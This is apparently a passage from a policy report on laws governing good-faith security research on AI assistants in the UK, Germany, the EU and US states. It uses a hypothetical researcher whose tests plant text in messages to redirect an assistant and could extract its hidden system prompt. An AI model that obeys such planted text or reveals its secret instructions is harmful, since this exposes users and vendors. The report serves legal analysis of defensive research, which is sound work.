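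Patrick Vallance, the science minister, rejected proposals to amend the act in January 2025, arguing that they could give cyber criminals a loophole. His concern has some merit, because a criminal caught with a customer database could claim he was about to report the flaw he had used, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it. Belgium's 24-hour rule addresses this well, because anyone can check whether and when the notice arrived. CyberUp's principles have no equivalent, and adding a duty to report within a few days would make the defence harder to abuse while placing little burden on good-faith researchers.

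The AI tools that researchers now use strengthen the case for reform but make a defence harder to draft. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need to run automated scans and "agentic red-teaming" at machine speed, which Parliament couldn't have foreseen in 1990. But an agent can scan thousands of strangers' systems in an afternoon. It is hard to say in advance that the benefits of such a scan outweigh its harms, and a court may struggle to apply a defence written for a person who examines one system at a time.

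### The reform announced in May 2026

The UK Parliament has considered a defence several times in the past year. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to update the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and was exploring a statutory defence for researchers who follow certain rules. On 24 February 2026 a Commons committee debated two proposed additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. One would have required ministers to review the 1990 act, and the other would have required a review of whether a defence for ethical vulnerability research would improve security. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* reproduces both. The MPs who proposed them withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

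In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Doocey tried to amend the Crime and Policing Bill. Parallel Parliament records that the Conservative front bench supported the intentions behind their amendment on 4 March. The government kept the matter for its own bill.

The UK government announced a National Security Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. Computer Weekly reported that the bill would reform the Computer Misuse Act, introduce orders to restrict the behaviour of cyber criminals, and create new powers to search people suspected of hiding evidence. The government said the reform would "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". That could equally mean a statutory defence or a licence for accredited firms, and such a licence would not cover Dana. CyberUp said the test was whether the bill delivered a "clear, workable statutory defence" for good-faith work.

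Parliament has since passed another measure with a confusingly similar name. The National Security (State Threats) Bill had its second reading in the Commons on 17 June, when the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, presented it as a relatively short bill against threats from foreign powers, chiefly Russia, China and Iran (Westminster Brief, *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, 2026). MPs approved its third reading the same day without a vote (TheyWorkForYou, *House of Commons*, 2026). It came into force in July, according to Jarvis (*Security Minister's speech at the International Security Expo*, 2026).

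That act appears to be separate from the promised reform. After the King's Speech, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill that would change the 1990 act as "forthcoming". The government does not seem to have published the bill's text by late November 2026, so it is unclear whether the bill will contain a defence, or whether any defence would cover tests of AI.

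The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is much further along, but it is unlikely to give researchers a defence. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Lords defeated the government on the bill twice in October, over regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers. Neither vote concerned researchers. By 24 November, MPs were voting on the Lords' changes, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

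For now, researchers in the UK are protected only by the vendor's permission and the prosecutor's discretion. The UK's plan to authorise a few people to carry out tests involving illegal images won't protect researchers from charges of unauthorised access, because it covers different offences.

### Germany's position

British campaigners often name Germany as a country that already protects researchers. CyberUp's April 2026 report lists it with Australia, Belgium, France, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States. In the Lords, Holmes named it among the countries ahead of the UK in *Amendment 360*.

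German law doesn't protect good-faith researchers. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper for the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik), that sections 202a to 202c of the criminal code punish spying on data, intercepting it and preparing to do either, whatever the person's motive. The governing parties made legal certainty for security research a goal in their coalition agreement, but had not achieved it by August 2026. The society has criticised these provisions, particularly the one on hacking tools, since they took their present form in 2007.

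The mistake may come from a draft law that the German justice ministry proposed in November 2024, under which access would not count as unauthorised if the person meant to find a security hole and report it. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and the draft never became law. CyberUp also seems to define protection loosely. Its list includes the United States, though American researchers rely mainly on a prosecutors' policy and the CFAA has no exemption. France gives researchers more limited protection by allowing its cybersecurity agency not to pass a good-faith reporter's details to prosecutors.

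A German case shows the effect of having no exemption. Hendrik Heinle, an IT expert, found a serious hole in Modern Solutions' e-commerce software and investigated it himself to protect customers' data. The courts convicted him of getting into password-protected systems, even though the vendor's security had serious defects. Under Belgian rules, the outcome would have depended on whether he did more than necessary and whether he reported in time.

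The conviction seems to have changed how other researchers report flaws. Petersen and colleagues say that researchers who fear prosecution now avoid contacting companies directly. They report instead through the Federal Office for Information Security or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that relies on volunteers, and both receive more reports than they can comfortably handle. These findings come from three workshops and several interviews in May and June 2026 with people from security research, the car industry and digital-rights groups. People who attend workshops on reforming hacking law are more likely than others to want reform, but the two organisations could count the extra reports.

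For AI, the most uncertain part of German law is what counts as a protection. Section 202a applies when someone gets past a protection to reach data not meant for them. Dana's tests are safe because the messages she invented were hers. If she extracted Alder's hidden system prompt, Alder could argue that its instruction to the model to keep the prompt secret was a protection, though a weak one. Heinle's conviction suggests that a vendor's poor security doesn't necessarily excuse the person who gets past it. Petersen and colleagues list trade-secret and copyright law among the other rules that affect researchers, so changing the criminal code alone wouldn't settle everything.

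### What the European Union requires

The EU lets each member state decide whether good-faith security research is a crime. NIS2 encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but only in its preamble, which isn't binding. This is why Belgium and Portugal could use the directive as an opportunity to create an exemption, while Germany has none.

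NIS2 requires every member state to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator has to help people who report flaws, let them remain anonymous if they ask, contact the companies concerned, and negotiate a timetable when a flaw affects several companies. Dana could ask the coordinator to approach Birch and Cedar, so she wouldn't have to test their assistants herself. In a country without an exemption, though, she would be telling a public body about conduct that might be an offence.

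The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, covers products with digital elements, such as routers, phone apps and installed software. From December 2027, their makers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish an address for reports. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. This reporting duty doesn't apply to a flaw that only a good-faith researcher has used.

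Whether the act covers an AI assistant depends on how the vendor sells it. If Alder offers a phone app that can't work without Alder's servers, the act probably covers both. If customers only visit a website, the assistant is probably a service outside the act, although NIS2 may apply to the company that runs it. A researcher might therefore find a legally required reporting address for the app but none for the website, even though both use the same model.

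Petersen and colleagues point out a contradiction in Germany, where the Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report vulnerabilities but the criminal code deters the outsiders who could tell companies about them. A vendor can receive a report at its published address and then file a complaint against the sender. Requiring vendors to accept reports is much less useful without a rule against punishing the people who make them.

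The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and secure the models against theft. Developers can do this with their own staff and contractors. The act gives uninvited testers no right of access and no legal defence.

The act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models and publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working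 days.

This promise is the closest European regulation comes to the two commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, since it covers researchers' accounts as well as lawsuits. The limit on delay is better than the secrecy terms in most vendors' policies. A developer can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, so breaking the promise could hurt its standing with the regulator.

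It protects few people, however. Developers set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a company can leave out its critics, as it can with vetted access. The code also covers only a short list of very serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A study of bias in job applications would usually fall outside it, as would Dana's email test, which she did as an ordinary customer. Developers can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

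### American state laws on frontier AI

Several American states have passed or proposed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten measures in seven states. Four are now law, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. These four require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, and some also require audits. None of the ten measures makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

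California's statute fits this reading. It protects whistleblowers only if they are employees of the developer who work on assessing such risks. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but the statute gives them no immunity for how they discovered it. If Dana found something serious enough to report, reporting it would not change her legal risks.

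Disclose.io focuses mainly on researchers who *use* an AI model to test other systems. The measures set out different risks for developers to guard against.

| Measure | How it describes the cyber risk | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 (both bills) | A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
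| Laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, and a Massachusetts bill | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 (bill) | Does not name cyberattacks | 25 deaths |

The Michigan wording is the broadest, because it covers any help from a model and applies whether or not the system's owner agreed to the test. The Californian wording doesn't cover a person who directs the model herself. Without its requirement of enormous harm, it could still cover an agent that carries out an authorised test alone overnight.

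Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as an intrusion that goes beyond what the owner has permitted and that also alters data, damages a system or makes either unavailable. A test that the owner has agreed to is therefore not a cyberattack, whatever tools the tester used. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states, and it is clearly better than Michigan's. But the definition affects only which risks a developer must plan for. It doesn't stop the developer from treating an authorised tester as an attacker, and it doesn't help a researcher who had no permission. It also seems to leave out an intrusion that only copies secrets, which is what Dana's flaw would allow.

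No legitimate test comes near causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so read literally, these laws hardly concern researchers. Disclose.io suspects that the laws affect them indirectly. A developer can't tell from one request whether it will lead to a catastrophe, so it tends to restrict the capability itself, such as help with writing an attack. The laws then give the developer another reason to refuse a doubtful request, but no reason to check whether the user has permission.

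Disclose.io labels this an inference, and it should be treated as one until somebody measures it. Developers were already refusing requests for help with hacking before any of these bills existed, and they have commercial reasons to serve security firms as well as legal reasons to be careful. A researcher could test the claim by repeatedly sending the same products a fixed set of requests, each with proof of the system owner's consent, and recording whether refusals rise when a law takes effect. Even then, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of the developers' own changes to their models.

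If the inference is right, it affects Dana too. To measure the flaw she found properly, she might want a model to write 50 variations of the planted text and try each one. A refusal would slow her down, and none of the ten measures would entitle her to a different answer, even if she showed written permission from the developer, Alder.
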